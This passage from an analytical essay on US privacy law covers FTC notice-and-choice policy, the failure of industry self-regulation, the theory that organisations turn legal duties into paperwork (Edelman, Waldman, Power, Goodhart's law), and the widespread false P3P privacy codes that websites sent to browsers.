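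Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. They found that the FTC, privacy advocates, the growing privacy profession, and pressure from the market and the media had all pushed companies beyond notice and consent. The officers increasingly aimed to avoid violating customers' expectations. Breach notices add to the pressure on companies because they expose a company's failure to its customers and the press. This standard covers much more than security, since few shoppers expect a retailer to read their prescriptions.

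These findings are evidence that some companies' idea of privacy was broadening while breach laws spread. But officers chosen as leaders probably worked for better companies than average, and they were describing their own work. Mulligan was also the lawyer who had suggested the California duty to Simitian.

Greater attention to breaches did not always increase funding for other privacy work. In *How IT and Infosec Value Privacy*, a survey of company professionals, 39% of respondents reported a significant cyber incident. These incidents did not seem to affect privacy budgets, but budgets rose when a regulator became involved.

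### Solove and Hartzog's case against the focus on breaches

In *Breached!*, Solove and Hartzog divide data security law into three types and argue that all of them react too late. Breach notification laws require companies to tell people about a theft, but don't prevent it or repair the damage. Other laws require safeguards, but officials usually enforce them only after a breach, when a penalty adds little to what the company is already losing. Private lawsuits make breaches more expensive, but courts often dismiss them because judges struggle to see how the victims were harmed.

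This focus also makes penalties depend too much on luck. Solove and Hartzog complain that a company can create enormous risks and pay nothing if no one steals its data, while another pays for a breach with little regard for how sensible its precautions were. The makers of insecure software and devices often escape attention altogether.

American officials still recognised that privacy meant more than security. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security adopted eight principles for its own use of data, including data minimisation and limits on use as well as security. But security acquired its own laws, budgets and specialists, while the other principles constrained businesses much less.

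Solove and Hartzog argue that this separation weakens security too, because a thief can steal only what an organisation has kept. Their main example is the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background checks on millions of federal employees and retirees. The files included debts, drug use and psychological history, and some of the agency's data went back decades. In a breach revealed in 2015, hackers accessed about 21.5 million records. Better security might have kept them out, but deleting old files would have limited the damage once they got in.

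The FTC had applied some of this reasoning in the BJ's case, where it objected that the stores kept card data longer than they needed to. A limit on how long companies keep data can therefore enter the law as a security measure. But a limit justified this way protects people only from data thieves, and gives a company no reason to delete data that it stores safely and uses every day to profile its customers.

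## Who drove the narrowing of privacy?

Companies that profited from personal data had the clearest motive for narrowing privacy, but they did not act alone. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration and the FTC encouraged self-regulation, in which companies write their own privacy rules and police one another. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law instead, then dropped the request in 2001 under a new chairman.

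### The White House framework of 1997

Posted privacy policies were progress compared with the mid-1990s, when websites had no general duty to tell visitors what they collected. In 1996, Christine Varney, then an FTC commissioner, attended a workshop where the operators of a popular children's game defended the questions players had to answer before playing, such as whether their parents went to church. She told a July 1999 hearing that about half the people in the room considered this normal (Senate Commerce Committee, *S. 809, Online Privacy Protection Act of 1999*, 2002).

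In July 1997 the White House set out its policy on internet business in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. On privacy, it emphasised awareness and choice, meaning that companies should tell people what they collect and how they will use it, and give them a meaningful way to limit that use. It also said people deserved redress if improper uses or inaccurate records harmed them. The administration wanted self-regulation to achieve this and said it would reconsider if that failed. Notice and choice were therefore central to White House policy a year before the FTC published its five principles.

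The Commerce Department took the same approach when it negotiated the Safe Harbor agreement with the EU in 2000. European law restricted exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Under the agreement, American companies could receive the data if they declared each year that they followed rules in seven areas, including data integrity and transfers to third parties. This list was longer than the FTC's because Europe insisted. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of self-regulation published by the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, reports that American businesses had pressed the department to intervene, and that the department did very little to check their declarations.

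The same decade also produced binding privacy laws. Swire's *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* cites the health insurance law that led to the medical privacy rules, and the 1998 children's act. Officials were willing to regulate data they considered especially sensitive, but preferred self-regulation for most other data.

### The industry groups

Data brokers organised first. In June 1997, companies that sold information used to identify or locate people announced the Individual Reference Services Group at an FTC workshop. Its fourteen members included Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis. They went beyond notice and agreed to limit their conduct by restricting who could buy non-public information from them. The FTC recommended giving the group a chance, although the group's rules gave people no way to see the public-record information that members held about them.

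Varney left the FTC and in 1998 founded the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 companies and trade associations. Its guidelines required members to post a clear policy and let people opt out of uses of their data unrelated to the original purpose. The guidelines also expected members to protect data and take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. The FTC left the accuracy duty out of the law it proposed in 2000. But the guidelines did not limit what members could collect, and Varney told the Senate that the group had no "per se access requirement".

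Advertising networks, which track people across many websites, announced the Network Advertising Initiative at another FTC workshop in 1999. It began with twelve companies. Its main protection was an opt-out cookie, a small file in a person's browser that marked them as having refused targeted advertising. People who cleared their cookies also deleted the opt-out.

### The FTC asks for time, then for a law

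In 1998 the FTC found that only 14% of websites disclosed anything about their data practices, and leading companies asked for a chance to improve. A year later, an industry-funded survey by Georgetown University put the share at 66%. Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, told a July 1999 hearing that he was "astonished". The two surveys used different samples, so their figures were not directly comparable. Only 10% of sites in the Georgetown survey addressed notice, choice, access and security. The commission still advised against a general law for the time being, with Commissioner Sheila Anthony dissenting in part.

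Marc Rotenberg, director of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that many sites simply announced in their new notices that they collected personal information and used it for marketing. "A privacy policy is not the same as privacy protection," he told the senators. If every site posted such a notice, people would have to give up their privacy or stay offline.

The senators also heard a broader proposal from Deirdre Mulligan, who represented CDT at the hearing and later suggested California's breach notification duty. In her written testimony, she called notice, choice, access and security a "subset" of the older fair information principles, and proposed amending the bill before the committee to match the full set. So at least some of the people involved knew what the shorter list left out.

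By May 2000 Pitofsky had concluded that self-regulation was not enough. He explained why at a hearing printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *To Review the Federal Trade Commission's Survey of Privacy Policies* (2003). Some privacy disclosure appeared on 88% of sites, but it could be a statement that the site did not protect privacy at all. Only 55% told visitors what they collected and how they used it. Just 8% belonged to a seal programme, which lets a company display a badge while it follows the programme's rules. Pitofsky doubted that the threat of losing a badge would stop a company from selling data at a profit. The FTC voted three to two to ask Congress to make its four principles binding on commercial websites.

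### The case for notice alone

FTC Commissioner Thomas Leary dissented in part, in a statement published as *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000). He wrote that in most cases "clear and conspicuous notice alone should be sufficient". He argued that if customers understood what each company did with data, they could choose the companies whose practices they liked, and competition would push companies to improve. His precedent was the FTC's guides on environmental advertising, which specified when a company could call a product "recyclable" but did not require any product to be recyclable. Manufacturers had improved their products anyway.

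Leary also wanted the law to cover shops as well as websites. He accepted stricter rules for particular kinds of data or uses that carried a high risk of harm. But he also observed that nobody can retrieve personal information once it has spread, which weakens the case for relying on notice. A customer who learns too late that their information has spread gains little by switching to another company.

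Commissioner Orson Swindle opposed the request altogether. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he called the majority's report "embarrassingly flawed" and argued that any law should go "no further than Notice". He complained that the majority had not weighed the costs of regulation against its benefits. The report cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost online sellers up to $18 billion in sales by 2002, but Swindle pointed out that the forecasters had assumed that industry would do nothing and that the government would pass a privacy law.

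Varney, who testified for the Online Privacy Alliance, opposed giving the FTC broad power to write rules for the internet. She suggested that Congress work with industry and consumers to reach "the last 10 percent" of sites that disclosed nothing, and perhaps consider a simple standard for disclosures. When Senator John McCain asked whether she could understand Yahoo's privacy policy, she replied, "I do not think that is a fair test." She agreed that such policies were too complicated and explained that large companies had many business units and feared shareholder lawsuits over any inaccuracy.

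Leary, Swindle and Varney were all willing to consider a general law on notice, but not one that required companies to offer choice, access and security. This is the most direct evidence that influential people wanted a narrower law than the one the majority proposed. But the majority's proposal was also narrow, since it did not limit data collection either.

### Muris drops the request

Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001. That October, in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) called for "more law enforcement, not more laws". He thought it was too soon to know whether a general law would work or what it would cost, and he saw little sense in covering only websites when companies collected more data offline. He also argued against a broader law by pointing to the "barely comprehensible" privacy notices that banks had just mailed to their customers under an existing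 law based largely on notice.

Muris planned to increase the FTC's resources for privacy by 50%, and some advocates welcomed his programme, according to Internet News' *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda*. He also proposed a national "do not call" list, which would forbid telemarketers from phoning anyone who had signed up. This substantive rule would be stronger than the FTC's principle of choice because a single request would bind the whole industry.

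His programme focused on three kinds of harm: physical danger, economic injury such as identity theft, and intrusions such as unwanted calls. This gave the FTC clear targets, but it left less room for the objection that a company should not build a profile of someone at all.

### What became of the programmes

Gellman and Dixon found that most of the industry programmes of this period failed in at least one important way, and that many disappeared. They also describe two programmes not mentioned above. The BBBOnline privacy programme, run by the Better Business Bureaus, was the most demanding. It checked companies' practices, handled complaints and had 244 participating companies by 2000. Executives from IBM, Ford, AT&T and other companies formed the Privacy Leadership Initiative in June 2000, a month after the FTC asked for a law, and later announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign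 to show consumers how to protect their own privacy.

| Programme | Began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | No substantial activity reported after 2001 |
| BBBOnline privacy programme | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Fell to two members by 2002, revived around 2008 |
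| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Handed over its work in 2002 |

Gellman and Dixon conclude that companies created these programmes to avoid regulation and lost interest once the threat passed. In *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, Rubinstein reports similar complaints from others about incomplete principles and weak incentives.

The timing supports this conclusion, but the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 ruined many internet companies and would have shrunk the advertising group in any case. But the crash cannot explain why the group revived around 2008, just as the FTC was taking a renewed interest in online advertising.

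Gellman and Dixon are also too harsh on the data brokers. The brokers' group said it was closing because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act now regulated the information its members sold. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive because the Act did not cover those companies, but it did cover some of the data they sold. Earlier in 2001, a federal court had upheld rules under the Act that restricted the resale of identifying details from credit reports, in a case the group had brought.

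### The limits of the FTC's powers

The FTC had a legal reason to encourage privacy policies, because each one contained promises the agency could enforce. Pitofsky made this point at a 1999 Senate Commerce Committee hearing and suggested that another year of similar progress could bring disclosure to 90 or 95% of sites.

*The FTC as Internet Privacy Norm Entrepreneur*, by the law professor Steven Hetcher, calls the agency a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to change what a community regards as proper behaviour. The FTC did this partly by threatening enforcement, as Hetcher's *The De Facto Federal Privacy Commission* (2000) explains. The agency promoted the fair information principles and pressed websites to write them into their policies. Varney's testimony suggests that norms did change. She said that by 1999 nobody in the online industry seriously disputed that people were entitled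 to know what a site collected and to make choices about it.

In this account, the FTC broadened what companies thought they owed their customers, even though its list was shorter than the older ones. But a company could adopt the new norm in writing without following it. Hetcher later discussed websites "mimicking respect" for their users' privacy, in *Changing the Social Meaning of Privacy in Cyberspace*.

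The FTC went further when Congress had given it power to write rules. It required parental consent under the children's act, and an earlier telemarketing law allowed Muris to propose the "do not call" list. Gellman and Dixon argue that the agency moved towards self-regulation because it lacked such power over privacy in general and so had no alternative to offer.

This explains the FTC's enthusiasm for posted policies, but not what it requested in 2000. The agency was asking Congress for new powers, so it could have asked for limits on collection and on new uses, but it asked for its own four principles instead.

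### Westin and privacy as control

The legal scholar Alan Westin supplied a theory that suited notice and choice. In his 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*, he defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. If privacy is control, a company respects it by telling people what it plans to do and letting them refuse. Fixed limits on data use can even seem to interfere with people's freedom to agree.

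Westin's influence on the FTC is easiest to trace through his opinion surveys. At the 1999 hearing, Pitofsky cited a new Westin study in which 85% of consumers cared mainly or only about notice and consent. He added that people who had opted out had little reason to worry about access or security, though he did not think notice and an opt-out were enough. Muris also cited Westin's work, including a survey for ChoicePoint, the data broker that later sold records to criminals.

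But control does not require an opt-out. In May 2000, Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill that required companies to get consent before collecting or using data. He said it would give "consumers, not companies, control" of their information. In testimony, Mulligan also treated prior consent as the surest form of control. Westin's theory helps explain why choice replaced limits that nobody could waive, but it doesn't explain why a customer's silence came to count as a choice. Commercial interest better explains that, since most people leave default settings alone.

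### What a website survey can count

Swindle described how the FTC's 2000 survey scored the wording of privacy policies. A site passed on access if it said people could review, correct or delete at least some of their information. It passed on security if it said it took steps to protect data, and nobody tested whether either statement was true.

Varney unintentionally showed the problem with this method in 1999. She had asked website operators why so few of their policies mentioned security, and most laughed and said that of course they protected their databases. They had not known they were supposed to say so and would now add a sentence, which would improve their scores without changing their security.

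The surveys also affected the scope of the proposed law. Leary complained that the FTC wanted to regulate only websites because it had surveyed only websites, which he called "thinking upside down". Pitofsky partly conceded this at the Senate Commerce Committee's 2000 hearing. He said that the FTC had not examined offline privacy, and that he had slowly come to think people might deserve protection there too.

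Still, the survey results did not determine the policy, since the majority used them to justify a law and Swindle used them to argue against one. The FTC could also have used the same method to study limits on new uses, by having surveyors count the sites that promised to use data only for the original purpose.

### What would count as evidence of intent

Companies can oppose a law without trying to change what privacy means. The best evidence that they were trying to change it would be internal memos or participants' testimony showing that they promoted notice because they expected it to displace stricter limits. Neither the Senate hearings nor Gellman and Dixon's history contains such memos or testimony.

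There is much better evidence that companies wanted to avoid a general law. Varney publicly argued against broad FTC powers, and business leaders launched the Privacy Leadership Initiative within weeks of the FTC's request. The Online Privacy Alliance also promoted a measure of success that its members could easily meet. On its website, the group described the growing number of posted privacy policies as one of the most important signs that self-regulation was working.

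The officials' motives were more mixed. Leary and Swindle gave detailed reasons for trusting markets, and Pitofsky changed his position when he thought the evidence had changed. The Substack post's claim that someone narrowed privacy "on purpose" therefore fits the campaign against a general law fairly well but the FTC's shorter list poorly, because the officials who drew up that list later tried to make it binding on the companies.

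## Why do organisations turn broad duties into paperwork?

Lobbying helps explain which privacy laws Congress passed, but managers and lawyers inside each company decide what those laws mean for everyday work. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) studied how American employers interpreted the ban on discrimination in *Working Law*. In her theory of legal endogeneity, organisations shape the law that should constrain them, because courts and regulators adopt the organisations' own practices as the standard.

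### Six steps in anti-discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Large inequalities at work remained fifty years later, and Edelman wanted to know why. Her explanation has six steps:

1. The law is ambiguous. Title VII doesn't define discrimination or say how a court should recognise it, so employers have to work out for themselves what compliance involves.
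2. Professionals present the law as a risk to the firm. Personnel managers and company lawyers advise executives on how to avoid lawsuits, which is not the same as how to treat employees fairly. They also exaggerate the danger so that firms will buy compliance measures, according to Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a 2018 review of Edelman's book.
3. Symbolic structures spread. Firms adopt anti-discrimination policies, diversity officers, training and grievance procedures, and copy each other's. Some of these help, but a firm can also write a policy it never enforces or hire an officer with no power.
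4. Managers recast legal aims as business aims. They start to promote "diversity" because it is good for profits, and stretch the word to cover differences in dress or communication style. Race and sex become two items on a long list.
5. The structures shape how employees raise grievances. An employee complains first to a company officer, and company staff decide whether the complaint has merit. If the employee later sues, much of the argument is about the procedure instead of the discrimination.
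6. Courts defer to the structures. Judges begin by mentioning them, then treat them as relevant, and finally accept their mere existence as evidence that the company did not discriminate.

In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the company's procedures. Dobbin complains that judges can now look for a grievance procedure and "check the box". The defence requires more than that, because an employer whose employees are afraid to use its procedure has hardly taken reasonable care. But the defence only works as intended if judges examine the procedure.

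### How often judges deferred

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the sixth step on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a structure as evidence of fair treatment without really examining whether it worked, or despite strong signs that it did not. They found that deference increased over time and was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as the employer's motives.

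Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to see who won. In the district courts, where cases begin, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, almost as large a drop as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate.

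In one example from 1984, an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination against a hospital. The court noted that the dismissed man had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". It also accepted the hospital's claim that it was reducing its workforce, although he was the only person dismissed. In a case from 2000, under a company's harassment policy, a woman was supposed to complain first to her supervisor, the person she accused. The court still ruled for the company and said that "any reasonable policy will do".

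Readers can't tell from a written opinion whether the judge relied on a structure or cited it to justify a decision already made. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that judges were only rationalising. The link between deference and employer victories was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked to win without a trial, a stage when judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. But the researchers did not measure whether the unexamined structures worked, so some of these employers may have deserved to win.

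### The same steps in privacy

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the law professor Ari Waldman (2020) argues that privacy law is going through the same six steps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for privacy "by design and by default" without explaining what designers must do. The FTC requires "adequate" notice but has never defined "adequate". Solove and Hartzog think that lawyers can work out such terms from the FTC's settlements, but Waldman replies that companies act on their own interpretations long before a regulator or court rules. He also adds to Edelman's first step that clear rules can cause the same trouble if they are purely procedural.

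A new profession interprets these rules for companies. The title "chief privacy officer" first became prominent in 1999, and the profession's main association had over 13,000 members by 2013, according to Swire. The GDPR requires companies to consider the risks to the people whose data they hold. But one company lawyer told Waldman that many privacy programmes deal with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Collecting less data then becomes a way to limit the company's liability. Waldman accepts that this approach can help, because a possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives' attention.

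The third step, symbolic structures, appears in Waldman's account of privacy reviews. Before using data in a risky way, a company should assess the likely effects on people and decide whether to go ahead. If it treats the assessment as an end in itself, it produces a record but reconsiders nothing. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Business aims enter through vendors' sales pitches as well as through management. One software firm offers a "GDPR Accelerator" that promises compliance "in record time". The number of vendors in the association's directory rose from 51 in 2017 to 192 in 2018.

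The evidence for the fifth step is weaker. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Waldman infers that such records discourage customers and regulators from challenging a company. That is plausible, but Waldman gives no example of a customer who dropped a claim because of a company's records. American privacy claims also often fail for other reasons, such as the difficulty of proving financial damage.

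Waldman describes the last step, deference, as under way but incomplete. Some of Waldman's examples are weak. The FTC's 2000 complaint against the online shop Toysmart mentioned that the shop displayed a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, but since this was a complaint against Toysmart, the seal gave it little protection. The FTC has also judged companies' encryption by "industry standards". This lets an industry influence the baseline, but in Waldman's cases the FTC used it against firms that fell short.

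Privacy assessments ordered by the FTC are an example of a broad duty turned into paperwork. In 2011 Google settled an FTC case over its social network Buzz and agreed to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The first report concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, but Waldman found that it cited Google's own answers as the evidence. Only a redacted version is public, so the full report may contain more. Facebook's assessments also relied on the company's statements.

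### What Waldman's interviews can show

Waldman met many of the interviewees at privacy industry conferences between 2017 and 2019. They worked in technology, aerospace, retail, finance and travel, and some would speak only anonymously. Waldman also surveyed and interviewed companies that sell compliance products, watched demonstrations, joined webinars and read trade journals. A related twenty-month project added interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy officers. Some early interviewees suggested others. Because this method tends to find people who know each other, Waldman recruited more widely through engineering conferences and mailing lists.

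Interviews like these are good evidence of how people in the industry understand their work. When compliance staff say they keep records to defend the company, they have little reason to invent it. But thirteen people are too few to show how common an attitude is. The interviews also don't show that customers' data would have been safer without the paperwork, because Waldman had no similar companies without it for comparison. Waldman says many privacy structures do restrain abuse, yet calls the trend towards compliance in name only "unmistakable". To establish a trend, someone would have to measure the same thing at several points in time, as Edelman did with court opinions.

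### Newer laws built on rights and compliance

From 2018 to 2021, members of Congress introduced eleven proposals for a general privacy law, and the states considered forty bills and two ballot initiatives. Waldman (2021), in *The New Privacy Law*, finds that nearly all of them combined individual rights, such as a right to see one's data, with compliance work inside the company. Together they would have created sixteen kinds of internal programme, office or practice, including staff training, record-keeping, impact assessments and audits. Waldman traces this model in the United States to the FTC's settlement with Google.

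Waldman concedes that these proposals require more of companies than posting a notice, but argues that they don't meaningfully limit the business of collecting data. One bill, the SAFE DATA Act, would have let a professional standards body write rules and treated companies that followed them as complying with the law. In Edelman's account, judges took decades to become that deferential. The bill would have put this deference in the statute from the start, much as some AI laws rely on frameworks that developers write.

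Other scholars attribute the bills' similarity to the influence of the GDPR and California's privacy act, which took effect in 2020. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman argues that the cause is habit, because people who spend years completing assessments and clicking consent buttons come to see these tasks as what privacy law is. His explanation is harder to test, since legislators who copied the GDPR would also have produced similar bills.

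However, at least 36 of the newer proposals would restore the right of access that HEW wanted in 1973 and the FTC largely gave up after 2000. Besides requiring assessments and records, the GDPR limits new uses of data and requires companies to collect no more than they need. Such a law repeats the older pattern only if regulators accept the paperwork as a substitute for obeying those limits.

### Power on auditing the control system

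Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offered a different explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could not watch every operation or lecture, and often lacked the expertise to judge one, so they examined each organisation's own control system, a practice Power called the "control of control". They checked whether the organisation had procedures, whether someone monitored them, and whether the records were complete.

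Organisations then have to make their work auditable, and Power described two ways this can go wrong. In some organisations, a few people deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit has little effect. In others, the audit changes the work because staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record.

Power's mechanism can affect even an honest audit of an honest organisation, because checking the work directly takes a lot of effort. It doesn't depend on a vague law or on a company that wants to avoid lawsuits. The Google assessment fits Power's explanation as well as Edelman's, since no assessor could have followed all of Google's data.

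### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Economists had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which governments hoped to use to steer it. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that such relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control, because banks and borrowers change their behaviour. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

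In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more decisions depend on a number, the more pressure people feel to manipulate it, and the more they distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, police in Washington were under political pressure to reduce crime and recorded some offences as less serious ones. In another, a contractor whose pay depended on test scores taught pupils the answers to specific questions.

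The two laws overlap, but people can defeat a measure without falsifying anything. For example, the website operators who spoke to Christine Varney could do so by adding one true sentence about security to their policies.

### How the predictions differ

Suppose a law tells companies to delete customer data they no longer need. Each mechanism would cause the law to fail in a different way:

| Mechanism | How the deletion rule fails | Where to expect it | What should help |
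|---|---|---|---|
| Legal endogeneity | The company writes a deletion policy, and the regulator accepts the policy as proof | The law is vague and results are hard to measure | Clearer duties, and regulators who check whether policies work |
| Auditing the control system | The auditor confirms that managers review the policy every year, but never opens the database | The activity is too large or technical to check in full | Checking samples of the data |
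| Goodhart's law | The regulator sets a target for the total amount of old data, so the company deletes bulky server logs and keeps its customer profiles | A measure that used to track the aim becomes a target | Several measures, including some that companies can't predict |
| Campbell's law | Staff relabel old records as "active" so that they don't count | Penalties or careers depend on numbers that staff report themselves | Outsiders who collect the numbers |

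A review quoted by the publisher of *Working Law* identifies three conditions that Edelman thought encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and professionals who stand between the law and the firm. Clear outcome measures should therefore weaken legal endogeneity, but they also give people a number to manipulate. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is an example. The legal limit was precise and the company hadn't written it, so Goodhart's and Campbell's laws explain the case much better than Edelman's theory does.

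Targets sometimes work, though. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that employers promoted more women and minorities into management when the government held them accountable for specific, agreed goals and timetables. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. One likely reason is that the number of women in management is very close to what the law was trying to change, so employers can't easily raise it without making progress. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) says that *Working Law* leaves open when symbolic structures might be effective. The research on promotions suggests that accountability for a result is part of the answer.

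### Bamberger and Mulligan's defence of privacy officers

Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Edelman and Waldman about the effects of ambiguous laws. The leading privacy officers they interviewed treated legal rules as a minimum. Waldman acknowledges that several described themselves as "stewards" of data who had to keep the trust of customers and employees. Bamberger and Mulligan think the FTC's vague standards helped these officers. Nobody knew which practice the agency would call unfair next, so a company could not protect itself with a fixed checklist. Officers could use this uncertainty to argue for more money and a say in new products.

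The 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground* compared the United States with Germany, Britain, France and Spain. It found the most influential privacy officers in the United States and Germany, although German law was much stricter. In France and Spain, companies had to do more formal work, such as registering their databases with the regulator, and they more often treated privacy as a narrow matter of legal compliance. This is evidence against the idea that vagueness itself leads to paperwork. It doesn't show that Americans had better protection, because a company can have an influential privacy officer and still collect a great deal of data.

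Both accounts could be accurate descriptions of different people. Waldman interviewed engineers and concluded that many of them decided privacy questions case by case and prioritised speed. They also tended to think of privacy as giving users choices, while privacy officers talked about trust. An officer may therefore describe an ambitious programme honestly even though little of it reaches the product. Engineers, in turn, may never hear about a project that the privacy office stopped before it got to them.

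### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

More interviews are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because they rely on people's descriptions of their own work. Researchers could instead choose companies at random and record what data their apps collect and share, before and after some of them give a privacy officer real authority. They could then compare those companies with similar ones that did not. Companies that gave the officer authority should begin to collect and share less than the law allows if Bamberger and Mulligan are right, but if Waldman is right, their paperwork should grow while their data practices stay much the same.

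Internal records would also help, especially a count of profitable products that the privacy office blocked or changed. A privacy office that approves everything might be working with very careful engineers, so researchers would need to check some approved products too.

Waldman's claim about deference needs a separate test, which could be modelled on Edelman's study of the courts. Researchers could read a random sample of regulators' investigations, including those that ended without a penalty, and count how often officials gave a company credit for its privacy programme without checking whether it worked. The FTC's published cases can't be used for this test because they mostly involve companies it decided to pursue.

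## Did notice, choice and breach rules protect people's privacy?

Notice and choice depends on customers reading privacy policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that the reading alone would take each American internet user 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day.

### How McDonald and Cranor reached 244 hours

They multiplied the time needed for one policy by the number of policies:

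- A typical policy on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words. That takes about 10 minutes at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education.
- The average user visited about 1,462 different websites a year, and would read each site's policy once.

Varying these inputs gave a range of 181 to 304 hours. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which contradicts its table. McDonald and Cranor also timed 212 people skimming policies in an online test. Participants needed about six minutes to find a company's street address at the end of its policy, which would add up to 154 hours a year.

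The number of websites is the weakest input to the estimate. The ratings company Nielsen had no annual figures, so McDonald and Cranor scaled up its data for March 2008. They also combined separate averages for home and work to get 171 different sites a month, although Nielsen's average for all users was 105. With 105 sites, the estimate falls to about 150 hours.

That is still far more reading than most people would ever do, and it leaves out comparing rival companies, which McDonald and Cranor thought might double the time. They valued the reading at $781 billion a year nationwide, when American companies spent about $21 billion on online advertising. The dollar figure is less solid than the hours because $617 billion of it comes from reading at work, which they valued at twice the average wage.

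Privacy policies can do some good even if few customers read them. Journalists, campaigners and regulators can read them on everyone's behalf, as FTC staff argued in 2010. But protection then depends on whether those readers can check that companies do what their policies say.

### P3P, a privacy policy for browsers

Software could also read privacy policies for people. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, spent five years on a system called the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) and published it in 2002. Cranor, who worked on P3P, tells its history in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*. A website described its privacy practices by choosing from fixed lists, including 17 categories of data and 12 purposes. A browser could then compare those choices with its user's preferences.

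Websites could also send a short version, called a compact policy, with each cookie. It was a string of codes, such as TEL for telemarketing, FIN for financial information and NID for no identifiable data. Microsoft built a filter for these codes into Internet Explorer 6, and kept it in later versions. On the default setting it worked like this:

1. A site tried to place a cookie in the browser and sent its codes along.
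2. The browser looked for combinations of codes on a list of bad ones, such as those for collecting identifiable data without offering an opt-in or opt-out.
3. If it found a bad combination, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks. It kept cookies from the site the user was visiting, but only until the end of the session.
4. It also blocked any third-party cookie that came without codes.
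5. It accepted everything else.

Advertising networks needed their cookies, so they now had a strong reason to send codes but much less reason to make them accurate. The browser ignored codes it did not recognise and never checked whether the required ones were there, so a site could get its cookies accepted by sending a made-up word.

People involved with P3P anticipated this. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) objected to a proposal to combine codes that the browser would accept with an extra code that the browser would ignore and that basically meant "just kidding". She warned that the FTC would probably consider this deceptive.

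### Errors at 11,176 websites

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) used software to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for codes that did not exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. For example, a site might declare that it used data for telemarketing but not that it collected contact details. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. The share was lower when they counted by domain name, at 4,696 of 19,820, or 24%, because some companies ran many sites with the same faulty codes.

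Amazon's entire compact policy was the made-up code "AMZN". Facebook's was "HONK" in 2009. By 2010 Facebook had switched to two real codes, but these covered only dispute handling, not how it used data. The browser accepted all of these policies.

Many other sites had copied their codes from advice on how to stop the browser blocking cookies. One incomplete set came from Microsoft's own support website and appeared 2,756 times. Another set came from a blog post and appeared 4,360 times. The software found no error in it, so the researchers checked 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no privacy policy for half of them, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the codes. The true share of misleading codes was therefore probably well above 34%.

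Some site managers made innocent mistakes, such as swapping letters or using codes from an early draft of the standard. The short format could also make an honest company look worse than it was. If a site shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself, its codes would suggest that it shared both.

As Goodhart's law would predict, the codes became unreliable once cookies depended on them. The filter would have accepted 99% of the compact policies in the study. Leon and colleagues thought stricter browser checks would reduce the errors they had measured but might lead to others that were harder to detect. Checking whether a site's codes were true required comparing them with what the site did, and nobody did that routinely. Customers sued Amazon, Facebook and Google, but by June 2012 no regulator had publicly taken action over false P3P codes. Facebook had meanwhile replaced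 its codes with a sentence saying it had no P3P policy, which the filter also accepted.

### TRUSTe's certified sites

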